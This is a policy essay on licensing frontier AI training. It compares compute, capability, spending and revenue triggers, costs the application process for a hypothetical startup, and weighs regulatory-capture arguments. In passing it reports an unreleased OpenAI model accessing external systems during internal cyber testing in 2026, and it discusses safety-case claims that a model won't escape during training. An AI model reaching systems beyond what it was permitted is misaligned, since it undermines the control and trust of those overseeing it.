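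Generating synthetic data (training text written by another model) can take more compute than the training itself. A model with a trillion active parameters would need about 2 × 10^25 operations to write 10 trillion tokens, while pretraining a smaller model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts the later training stages but doesn't mention the compute used to generate data, so a developer would presumably leave it out of the total.

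*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting broadly, because developers could otherwise game the count by moving work outside it. The total would include data curation, the models whose outputs train another model, repeated computation and abandoned branches of development. It would exclude openly available resources and accept reasonable estimates. This approach seems right for an incumbent with good records, but a team training its first large model will probably have more failed attempts than an experienced lab. A rule that counts failures could therefore require the newcomer to get a license for a model that the lab could train without one.

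Other questions are harder to settle with a definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, since all the compute used to run it might count as training. They also ask about a small model whose design came from a larger, covered one. Legislators can write an answer to each question into the statute, but the answers will be intricate, and training methods may change before anyone has litigated them.

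The formula also ignores the compute a model uses when it runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many problems when it has longer to work on them, and other leading developers soon built similar models. A few months later, OpenAI's smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the mini models probably did not cross 10^26 operations. A developer can also run hundreds of copies of a small model on one task. A law could set a separate threshold for compute in use, but total usage would mostly measure popularity, because a chatbot answering millions of easy questions would exceed the threshold first.

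Regulators could avoid some of these counting problems by looking at hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) mentions thresholds based on possessing computing infrastructure, however the owner uses it. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, defined a covered data center partly by a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. A center that size would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 percent of it. Officials can check a building more easily than a token count. But a startup that rents its chips doesn't own a data center, so a license for owners would apply to its cloud provider instead.

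### Measured capability

A capability trigger would require a license for models that can do certain dangerous things, such as helping to make a biological weapon. It is much closer to what the public worries about, and it would not go out of date as training became more efficient. The obstacle for a training license, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, is that developers generally can't measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it.

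The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" certain abilities. That definition can work for a ban on possessing or deploying a system. But if it determined which training runs need a license, founders would have to guess which abilities their model would have and which ones someone could easily add later.

Testing during the run helps only partly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may even be indeterminate until it ends. They add that a law triggered by finding a dangerous ability gives companies a reason not to look for one, and the public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

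A trigger can use predicted capability instead. The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model, even one trained with less compute, that could "reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained at that scale in 2024. A developer could try to predict this before training, using scaling laws and smaller trial runs. But established labs have years of private results to base the prediction on, while a new company would have to guess and risk a penalty if it guessed too low.

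A third approach is to require licenses for unfamiliar models. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical as new if it isn't on a federal list of substances already made in the United States, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that AI law could similarly distinguish well-understood models from poorly understood ones. Models would leave the licensed category as regulators came to understand them. This could help newcomers, since a company catching up with its rivals would mostly repeat what they had done. Officials would still need a way to decide before a run whether the resulting model would be familiar, and they would probably end up using compute.

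I would be surprised if a statute could use any capability test to decide whether training may start. Such a test works better as a second check, after training and before internal use or deployment, when there is a model to examine.

### Spending and revenue

A spending test uses the developer's budget, which is also known in advance. The final version of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill priced compute at average cloud rates when training began, so a company could not avoid coverage by using its own cheaper chips. A fixed dollar threshold exempts more runs each year as computing gets cheaper, which helps if the aim is to spare small companies.

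The FRONTIER Act counts money for security and evaluation as part of a developer's AI spending, so a company that spent heavily on safety would reach the higher tiers sooner than one that spent little on it. A drafter could fix this by excluding security and evaluation from the definition of AI spending.

A revenue test can miss new AI developers, because a company can train a frontier model before it sells anything. Revenue is easy to check, since companies already keep the figures for tax purposes. Revenue tests also work well in other fields, because in most industries a firm with no sales isn't doing much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions that federal wage law exempts some businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue.

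The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. Its lighter duties apply only above $50 million in revenue.

Suppose a company raises $2 billion in 2028 and trains the 1.1 × 10^26 model in the table that year. It starts selling in 2029 and earns $600 million in revenue. Under the draft's definitions, it would not count as a frontier developer in 2028 or 2029, and would become a large frontier developer in January 2030. A 10^26 compute test would cover it from its first training run. If Congress used the draft's revenue test to decide who needs a license, the company could train its first model, and perhaps a second, without one. An older company with similar plans and a profitable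 cloud business would have to apply.

In July, the FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue test for its basic duties, so those duties can now apply to a company without sales. Its two higher tiers still exclude such a company because they require both revenue and spending. The very large tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months.

### Regulating companies rather than models

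Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual training runs, in a paper they wrote before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

One argument for basing the test on the company instead of the model is that the largest companies change more slowly than their models do, so Congress would not have to revise the test as often. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that the frontier moves too fast for any model-based threshold to keep up.

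A rule about one model's properties would also miss some dangers. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, a foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or two models that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a sound product risky overnight. They contrast this with drugs, which regulators approve one at a time because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it ships.

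This is a strong argument for supervising companies, but it helps less in deciding which runs need a license, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI will train many small experimental models. Congress would have to either license the whole company, which is a charter, or add a second test to identify the important runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose a license and take no position on what duties should follow from their trigger.

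Because their test counts planned spending, it covers newcomers much better than a revenue test would. A startup with $2 billion and no customers would meet it as soon as it planned to spend half the money within the year, and its board papers and chip contracts would show the plan. But a company that spent $900 million every year would never meet it, while the FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would capture that spending early in the second year.

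A $1 billion test would also miss newcomers who train cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan see sparing smaller companies as an advantage, but it is a gap for a drafter who wants to know about every frontier run.

### Combining tests

A law covers more developers if they need to meet only one of two tests than if they must meet both, and this choice matters as much as the numbers in the tests. SB 1047 changed from requiring either of two tests to requiring two tests together between May and August 2024, when a cost floor replaced the predicted-capability test.

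| Trigger | Can the developer know before training? | Would it cover a well-funded company with no sales? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Yes, if the run is large enough | Misses efficient models and compute in use |
| Computing hardware | Yes | Only if it owns the hardware | Doesn't separate training from other work |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, but only after training | Discourages testing |
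| Predicted capability | Partly | Yes | Experts may disagree about the forecast |
| Planned company spending | Yes | Yes, above the dollar threshold | Doesn't identify which runs matter |
| Company revenue | Yes | No | Unrelated to what the company is building |
| Compute and revenue together | Yes | No | Has the same gap as revenue alone |

Planned compute is the best of these tests for a license to train, despite its faults. It can be known before training starts, it identifies a particular run, and it doesn't depend on whether the developer has customers. Drafters worried about powerful models trained with less compute could also set a lower compute threshold for companies whose planned spending exceeds a certain amount. A revenue test is better kept for fees and paperwork, where a mistake in a newcomer's favor does less harm.

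### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched with 10^25 after 1 / log10(r) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
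| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |

The slowest rate is close to the central estimate in Ho et al. (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 percent interval was five to fourteen months, or a yearly factor of between 5.3 and 1.8. A factor of six is slightly above that range. Sixteen is far above it and is best treated as a stress test, perhaps for a period in which AI systems do much of the research into training methods.

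Even the central estimate is an unreliable guide to the late 2020s. It is based on how well models built between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. The compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate, and the study predates most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

Drift in the compute needed for a given capability matters most when a license is meant to prevent particular harms. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone build a weapon in 2027, then at the slowest rate of drift a model trained with 10^25 can do so in 2029, and a license threshold of 10^26 won't cover it. Lowering the threshold to cover the smaller model would bring in many more developers, including some with quite modest resources.

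Efficiency gains weaken a fixed compute threshold less when the license is meant to keep private companies from rivaling a government program. A rival has to match the best models of its time, and the most ambitious developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to make their runs smaller. Most serious rivals would therefore stay above the threshold. The exception is a small group with a much better method than anyone else's. If its method were ten times as efficient, the group could train the equivalent of a 5 × 10^26-operation model with 5 × 10^25 operations and need no license.

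### Updating the threshold

American export controls on supercomputers had the same problem in the 1990s. The rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and ordinary computers soon exceeded the limit. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly, and that theoretical speed later became an obsolete measure, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. An AI statute may likewise need a new limit at first and eventually a different measure.

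S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which could drop compute. The definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That requires both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, so it is about as hard as passing a new law. At the middle rate in the table, the compute needed would fall tenfold during the sixteen months a proposal might take to get through. S. 5616 gave the executive branch even less power. The Secretary of Commerce would have recommended changes to Congress at least every two years, but they would have taken effect only if Congress acted.

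Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and give 180 days' notice of any change. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to take account of gains in algorithmic efficiency, even though such gains would often be a reason to lower the compute threshold.

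Other laws and bills let regulators raise or lower the threshold. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes. SB 1047 would have let a California agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the bill's $100 million minimum training cost.

A federal agency with similar powers would still be fairly slow. It would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of a major rule typically adds several months. Congress can shorten this process by setting a deadline or waiving some of the steps. Congress should also state plainly that the agency may change the definition. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an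 ambiguous statute, so a court might decide that permission to change the compute threshold does not include permission to switch to a different measure.

Congress could also write a schedule for lowering the threshold into the statute. A threshold that started at 10^26 and fell threefold each year would be 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and founders could plan around it. But if it should have fallen sixfold each year, it would be eight times too high after three years. The law could instead set the threshold as a share of the largest training run to date, which would keep the number of applicants steadier. Developers would then need to know the size of their competitors' runs, which is often secret.

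Officials could misuse the power to lower a threshold. If they knew that a new company was planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, they could reduce the limit to 3 × 10^25 just before the run started, so that it needed a license. The FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule would prevent this, but it would also prevent officials from lowering an outdated threshold. A drafter who wants to allow reductions can get much of the same protection by requiring long notice and exempting any run for which the developer had already committed money.

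## What a new applicant would have to show, pay and wait for

No federal agency has yet handled an application to train a frontier model, so any description of the procedure has to rely on bills and outlines. The most complete is the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a bill that the advocacy group drafted but no member of Congress introduced.

Newco is a hypothetical applicant in 2028 with $2 billion from investors and 100 employees. It has never trained a large model, and it wants to rent 10,000 chips for a training run of just over 10^26 operations.

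### Filing

A license can cover a single training run or a whole company. The Center's bill is an extreme case of licensing individual acts. *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading of the bill by the blogger thezvi, lists separate permits for hardware, training, holding the finished parameters and deployment. Each permit covers a particular cluster, system or model version, and a substantial change requires a new application. Newco would need three or four permits before it earned anything, depending on whether it or its cloud provider had to apply for the hardware. It would have to apply again to add a feature it hadn't listed in its training application, and thezvi found it unclear what would count as a feature.

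A company license involves fewer decisions, but it requires officials to judge the organization, which is hard when it has no history. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026 but has not introduced as a bill, takes this approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that it would require an independent chief safety officer, several reserved board seats and quarterly safety certifications that executives sign under penalty of perjury. Newco could arrange all of these before it trained anything, but they would show little about its engineering.

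One compromise would require a company to get an individual license for its first large run, then let it start similar runs by giving notice. Incumbents should have to get that first license too. Otherwise they would start with the easier procedure because of models that no agency had reviewed.

The model bill also has a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialized systems, such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, but Newco's general-purpose model wouldn't qualify for it. The Center for AI Policy had suggested a similar exemption about six months earlier in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023).

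Application fees are unlikely to matter much. The model bill sets no amounts, and the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* explains that open-source projects would be exempt. Charter fees would fund Jayapal's new authority. If that authority cost $50 million a year, the sum S. 5616 would have authorized for its review office, and twenty companies split the cost equally, each would pay $2.5 million a year. Newco could afford this, but a much smaller company might not be able to, so a drafter could scale the fee to planned spending.

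### Evidence before there is a model

An agency could ask each applicant for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer breaks its main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer who doubts the conclusion can look for the weak step. For a finished chatbot, one smaller claim might be that the model can't give useful help with a biological weapon, and the evidence might be the results of tests in which experts tried to get that help.

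No developer can offer this evidence before training, so in a safety case for a training run it has to argue instead that its plan is sound, including its forecast of what the model will be able to do and its rules for stopping if the forecast is wrong. The Center's bill would require much of this. According to thezvi, officials would look at the applicant's theory of how the model's abilities will develop, its planned response to surprises (up to a full halt), its compute budget and its protection against the model escaping during training.

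| Claim in the safety case | What Newco could file | What an incumbent could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities will stay within stated limits | Forecasts based on small trial runs | Past forecasts and how accurate they were |
| Nobody will steal the parameters | A security plan and an outside test of the rented cluster | Years of security logs |
| The developer will stop if the results are alarming | A test schedule, a written stopping rule and a named person who can enforce it | Earlier runs that it stopped |
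| The model won't escape during training | A test of the isolated network using another company's open-weight model | Experience with its own large models |

Newco could fill in every row, but mostly with plans. Its team may have done this work at a previous employer, although that employer would own the records.

Incumbents also already have much of the paperwork. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve protocols that leading AI companies have adopted to manage their models' risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both California law and the EU's AI Act, and the company could probably adapt it for a federal application within weeks. But an incumbent's track record can count against it. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its research controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according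 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Two versions of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, set different requirements for developers to meet before training a model. An early version would have required a developer to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about the model. Another version, according to the California Legislature's summary, required the ability to shut the model down fully and a written safety and security protocol. Newco could meet the second set of requirements with good engineers and a few months' work. The first would be easier for a company that had already built a similar model, because it required a judgment about a model that didn't exist yet.

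The scoring system in the Center's bill would make this disadvantage worse by giving weight to an applicant's resources, reputation and "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities." thezvi, who supports much of the bill, warns that these criteria could lock out newcomers or let an administration refuse an applicant it disliked. Reputation is some evidence of safety, and a regulator that ignored it would need stricter rules for everyone. But a drafter can ask for what a good reputation is supposed to indicate, such as a successful outside security test, which a newcomer can also obtain.

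A staged license would also help. Officials could approve the first tenth of Newco's compute based on its plan, then let it continue if tests at that point roughly matched its forecast. METR notes that company policies typically provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. Tests partway through a run can't establish what the finished model will be able to do, but they would give Newco a short track record of its own. Pausing at each stage would leave the cluster idle, so the run should continue while officials review the test results, unless the results reach a danger level set in advance.

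Drafters should be careful about asking applicants to show that a model will do more good than harm. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar test in outside assessments of the very largest developers. The U.S. House text defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. As a licensing requirement, this test would favor a company whose customers already show what its models are good for. Officials could also refuse a fifth or sixth similar model because they thought it offered the country little extra benefit, even if it was as safe as the others.

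### Testing

Testing can continue after the training license is granted, because officials can examine the finished model. The developer could run a government-designed test, as in S. 5616. This costs the agency little and lets a newcomer prepare if officials publish enough of the test, but the agency has to trust the developer's results. Jayapal's framework would instead require developers to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities, where a developer might have to wait for a place.

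The U.S. Senate text of S. 5616 measures a model's added danger against what a person could do without any covered frontier model. Newco's model could therefore look dangerous for giving help that models already on sale also give. Counting existing models in the baseline would avoid this, but then each release would make the next one look safer, and the standard would slowly loosen. It would be fairer to keep the stricter baseline and apply it to incumbents' models as well.

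Testing may require access to buildings as well as software. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would require labs to give the new AI secretary complete access to their physical and digital infrastructure, including data centers. Newco rents chips in a building that it doesn't own and shares with other customers. Before applying, it would need its cloud provider to agree to inspections, so a drafter should either require providers to cooperate or accept remote checks instead.

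### The decision

When the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be before training, the party with the burden of proof loses. A license normally puts that burden on the applicant. Anthropic's draft bill has no license and puts the burden on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and it would have to show a federal judge in Washington a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. S. 5616 is closer to the middle. The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes a "presumption of approval". The bill creates this presumption by leaving every model legal unless officials prohibit it.

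A licensing law could also split the burden of proof. Newco would have to show only that it had completed a fixed list of measures, such as running a security test and adopting a stopping rule. Officials could then refuse a license only by identifying a specific danger that those measures didn't address, though they wouldn't have to prove that harm would occur.

This works only if the agency publishes the list in advance, because companies can't prepare for a test they haven't seen. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases" using unspecified criteria. That claim needs more evidence, since ARI advocates for legislation and official policy on new models is still voluntary. A published list also has drawbacks. Developers can satisfy it without being careful, and it may omit a danger that nobody foresaw.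 thezvi makes a version of this argument for discretion, but also worries about favoritism. The agency could keep some flexibility by letting officials add a requirement, provided they state the reason and give the applicant time to meet it.

The statute should also specify what happens if officials miss their deadline. Automatic approval would let Newco start, but an understaffed agency might then let a dangerous run through. Automatic denial would at least give Newco a decision to challenge in court. The worst outcome for a newcomer is for the application to stay open indefinitely. Federal courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but they tend to be patient with agencies, and Newco could run out of money before the lawsuit ends.

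In the Center's bill, panels of three officials, chosen at random, would review each application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. thezvi notes that the bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet this deadline. Automatically approving any application still undecided after 90 days, with one 60-day extension if officials give a written reason, would limit the wait to 150 days. This would be safest if the agency could also suspend the license later. Congress would also have to fund enough reviewers, or the agency might refuse applications just to avoid approving them by default.

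### Appeals

If a developer lost its first review under S. 5616, requested a second and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, the three 90-day limits would add up to about nine months. The 90 days for a second review start when the office receives the request. This is a better rule than the one for a first review, where they start when the office accepts a notice.

The Center's bill lets an applicant appeal to a board, which can consider the case afresh, and then to a court. thezvi objects that this gives companies several chances to overturn a refusal, when the main danger is a wrongful approval. This objection is stronger for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released, than for training, which officials can still stop. Winning an appeal doesn't restore a startup's business if its investors have already left. A drafter could allow one quick appeal for training licenses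 and require officials to keep a written record, so that a court can decide without a second technical hearing.

### Renewal and existing models

Jayapal's charters would need reapproval every ten years. A company could plan around that, but ten years is a very long time in AI, so officials would need some way to respond between reapprovals. Under the Center's bill, a long renewal period is unnecessary because each substantially changed model requires its own permit.

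Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licensee that files a timely and sufficient renewal application for a continuing activity already keeps its old license until the agency decides. An existing licensee can therefore keep operating if the agency is slow, while Newco has to wait because it has no earlier license to extend.

Most incumbents will also have models on the market when the law takes effect, and the Center's bill exempts existing systems. Congress could instead make incumbents apply within a year or so and let them keep selling in the meantime. A permanent exemption avoids disrupting millions of users, but it lets incumbents earn money from models that officials have never reviewed while Newco waits for permission to build its first. It also requires deciding how much an incumbent can change an exempt model before it becomes a new one. If further training didn't make a model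 new, a company could keep improving an old one for years without applying. A temporary exemption that ends at the first substantial update seems fairer.

### What the run and the delay would cost

The rental cost of a training run is its total number of operations, divided by the useful operations each chip performs per hour, times the hourly price per chip. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2024, is rated at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and its successor, the B200, at about 2.25 × 10^15. The figures below assume that developers get 40 percent of the rated speed and pay $2 an hour for an H100 or $4 for a B200. Rental prices change often, so an applicant should use its own quotes.

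| For 10^26 operations | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second, per chip | 4 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^14 |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 31 million |
| Rental cost | $139 million | $123 million |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 289 days | 129 days |
| Cost of leaving 10,000 chips idle for six months | $88 million | $175 million |

A threshold run would cost Newco between 6 and 7 percent of its $2 billion. The company would spend much more in total because it would also have to pay for trial runs, failed runs, data and staff.

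Faster chips lower the cost of the run but raise the cost of the delay. If Newco rents the same cluster for the wait and the run, the idle cost as a share of the run's cost equals the length of the delay divided by the length of the run, whatever the price of a chip-hour. A six-month delay adds 63 percent to the cost of the H100 run and 142 percent to the cost of the B200 run. With 100,000 chips instead of 10,000, the idle cost would be ten times as high.

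Newco can avoid most of this bill by delaying the rental, subletting the chips or using them for smaller runs that don't need a license. It would still have to pay its staff, and 100 employees at an assumed $600,000 each per year would cost $30 million over six months. Its design would also become outdated. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, a competitor starting six months later could get the same result with 42 percent less compute. Newco could update its plan while it waited, unless any change sent its application to the back of the line. The statute should therefore let applicants make routine amendments without losing their place.

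eWeek reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards. The pause was voluntary, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models in the meantime. Unlike this incumbent, Newco would have no revenue during a similar wait.

The cheapest way to shorten the wait is to let companies apply before they have chips. Officials could then review the security plan while the cloud provider prepared the cluster. If each step took 90 days, the license would add no delay.

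### Would money or permission be the tighter limit?

Almost no one is able to train a frontier model as it is. A newcomer needs chips that the largest companies are also trying to buy, roughly 20 megawatts of power for a cluster of 10,000 B200s, and researchers who could earn a lot elsewhere. A cloud provider can supply the chips and power, but it will want a large spending commitment, even from a company with no sales. Text from the public internet is fairly easy to get, while good licensed data and records of how people use a model are harder to get.

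Some recent entrants got past the first of these barriers quickly. The funding amounts and valuations below come from company announcements and press reports.

| Company | Start | Early large funding round | Valuation in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Launched July 2023 | $6 billion, May 2024 | $24 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | Founded June 2024 | $1 billion, September 2024 | $5 billion |
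| Thinking Machines Lab | Launched February 2025 | $2 billion, July 2025 | $12 billion |
| Reflection AI | Founded 2024 | $2 billion, October 2025 | $8 billion |

Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion three months after it was founded, when it had about ten employees and no product. For such a company, a year-long license review could easily have taken longer than the fundraising. xAI says it built the first phase of its Memphis data center, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. A 90-day review could have finished during construction, but a nine-month review would have left the chips idle after construction ended.

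These four companies are a poor guide to other newcomers because their founders included Elon Musk and former leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and investors trusted them before there was anything to test. A company can also raise $2 billion without having trained a frontier model. Thinking Machines Lab's first product, released in October 2025, helped customers adapt open-weight models that other developers had built. Less famous founders would almost certainly run out of money before licensing became an obstacle. A license that rewarded reputation would favor the few people investors already favor.

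Jayapal's framework would limit even well-funded teams more by permission than by money. A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and all four companies passed that value in the rounds listed. Courts can't order Congress to vote, and a competitor could delay a vote by persuading only a few senators. Broadband Breakfast also reports that the framework would forbid a company from owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure, which would rule out xAI's approach of building its own data center.

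### Paperwork and uncertainty

Preparing the application would cost Newco about $7.5 million, less than 0.4 percent of its funding. That covers fifteen people working for six months at $600,000 a year each ($4.5 million) and outside security and safety tests ($3 million). Both amounts are guesses, but the true cost could be several times higher without changing Newco's plans.

The possibility of refusal matters far more to investors. Suppose they see a 30 percent chance that officials will say no. The expected loss is $60 million if the refusal comes after Newco has spent $200 million, and $450 million if it comes after Newco has spent $1.5 billion. An early decision therefore protects newcomers even when it is strict, and a deployment license that officials decide only after training is the most expensive kind to be refused.

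Investors also need to estimate the chance of refusal. If the requirements are published, they can hire a lawyer and an engineer to check whether Newco meets them. If the outcome depends on reputation or the national interest, they can only guess what officials will think, and some will put their money into an incumbent that already has its license.

An agency could help by issuing a preliminary decision before a company raises most of its money. Newco would submit its security design, safety plan and the names of its key staff, and officials would list what it still had to do. If Newco completed the list, they could refuse a license only because of new evidence of danger. Investors could release some of their money after the preliminary decision and the rest as Newco completed each item.

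## Whether licensing shields established companies from new ones

A license can favor established companies even when officials apply it fairly, because they already have the staff, records and revenue to get through the process. Critics suspect that these companies ask for licenses partly for this reason. They call the danger regulatory capture, meaning that rules come to benefit the firms they are supposed to control.

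In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that any industry with enough political power will use the state to keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new company become a major national airline since Congress created it in 1938. The board could reject a safe airline if it thought the public didn't need another one.

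### The charge against AI licensing

Most of the arguments date from the summer of 2023, just after OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress to require licenses. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) wrote that lobbying for licenses could be seen as regulatory capture. They expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and thought this would make AI less safe because if thousands of apps depend on one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. They also expected licensed companies to gain influence over later rules, because these companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

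Kapoor and Narayanan also thought governments could not enforce a license for more than a few years. Training Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, had taken 384 chips for 60 days. They priced this at under $1 million, using the lowest rental price they cite; the highest would make it about $2.3 million. As costs fell, they expected that too many people would be able to afford to train such a model for anyone to police them.

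These two arguments conflict if they are applied to the same developer, since a rule that nobody can enforce won't keep anybody out, but each can be true of different developers. A startup with investors and a cloud contract has to obey the law, while a hidden or foreign group may ignore it, so the license would mainly stop the newcomers that officials have least reason to fear. The prediction about costs holds for a fixed level of ability but less well for the frontier, where a run of just over 10^26 operations still costs more than $100 million at the rental prices assumed for Newco.

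In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) worried about what licensed companies would do with their lead. A company with full access to a strong model can use it to build the next one, while everyone else gets a restricted service. Licensing would widen the gap, because a new entrant would need an unelected board's permission to match the best existing models. Howard would regulate risky uses of AI but not its development, arguing that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because in 2026 an OpenAI model reached external systems during internal testing, before any customer had used it.

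*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 63 new medicines that put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion, and warns that heavy requirements for AI could act as a partial ban on smaller developers. Much of that money pays for research that a drug company would have to do anyway, so the figure overstates what the license costs. The paper also reports evidence in favor of licensing, from studies that found the quality of service improved in health care occupations that states began to license.

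Incumbents can benefit from these effects without corrupting anyone. Reason (2023) adds that they can also influence the design of the requirements. If an agency asks the industry what a good security plan looks like, the companies that already have one will answer, and the standard will probably resemble what they do.

### The supporters' answer

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed early case for licensing. They wanted licenses only for the riskiest activities, where other rules seemed inadequate, and thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. Three of the six main authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as Howard pointed out.

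"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) concedes that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that licensing developers could centralize power. Its proposed remedies include subsidies to help smaller organizations comply and powers to stop licensed companies from abusing their dominance. To limit regulatory capture, it suggests waiting periods before officials can work for companies they regulated, and a role for outside groups in writing the rules. The paper doesn't settle on a definition of the models covered, but it lists a compute threshold as one option. One advantage it gives is that compute is expensive, so a developer that crosses the threshold can probably afford to comply.

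Anderljung and colleagues are probably right about the paperwork, which would be a small expense for a company with $2 billion. But none of their remedies would speed up the decision on a newcomer's application or make a refusal less likely, and delay and refusal are the larger risks to its investors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a simpler protection for new companies when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. His written statement asked for licensing or registration above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", according to VICE's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he told Senator John Kennedy that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for any effort above a certain scale. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the law shouldn't hold back small companies,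 open-source projects, researchers or new startups. He said a compute limit would be the easiest way to separate these groups from licensed developers, but he preferred a test of what a model can do.

The other witnesses did not split between established companies that wanted strict rules and outsiders who opposed them. Gary Marcus, a professor and frequent critic of the industry, also wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. IBM's Christina Montgomery, whose company is much older than OpenAI, opposed a new agency and would accept licenses only for some models.

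Critics can find more support in a later exchange, when Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether he worried about corporate concentration. Altman expected relatively few companies to build the most advanced models and saw both benefits and dangers in that. One benefit was that officials would have fewer companies to watch closely, although he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. The argument for easier oversight is reasonable, but a regulator who accepted it would have a reason to refuse a license even to a careful new company.

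After the hearing, Altman responded to the criticism by writing, "Regulatory capture is bad, and we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold," according to Mammoth Times' *Should AI development require a license*. A critic quoted in the same article replied that even if Altman's motives were pure, other large companies would take advantage of a system that smaller ones could not afford.

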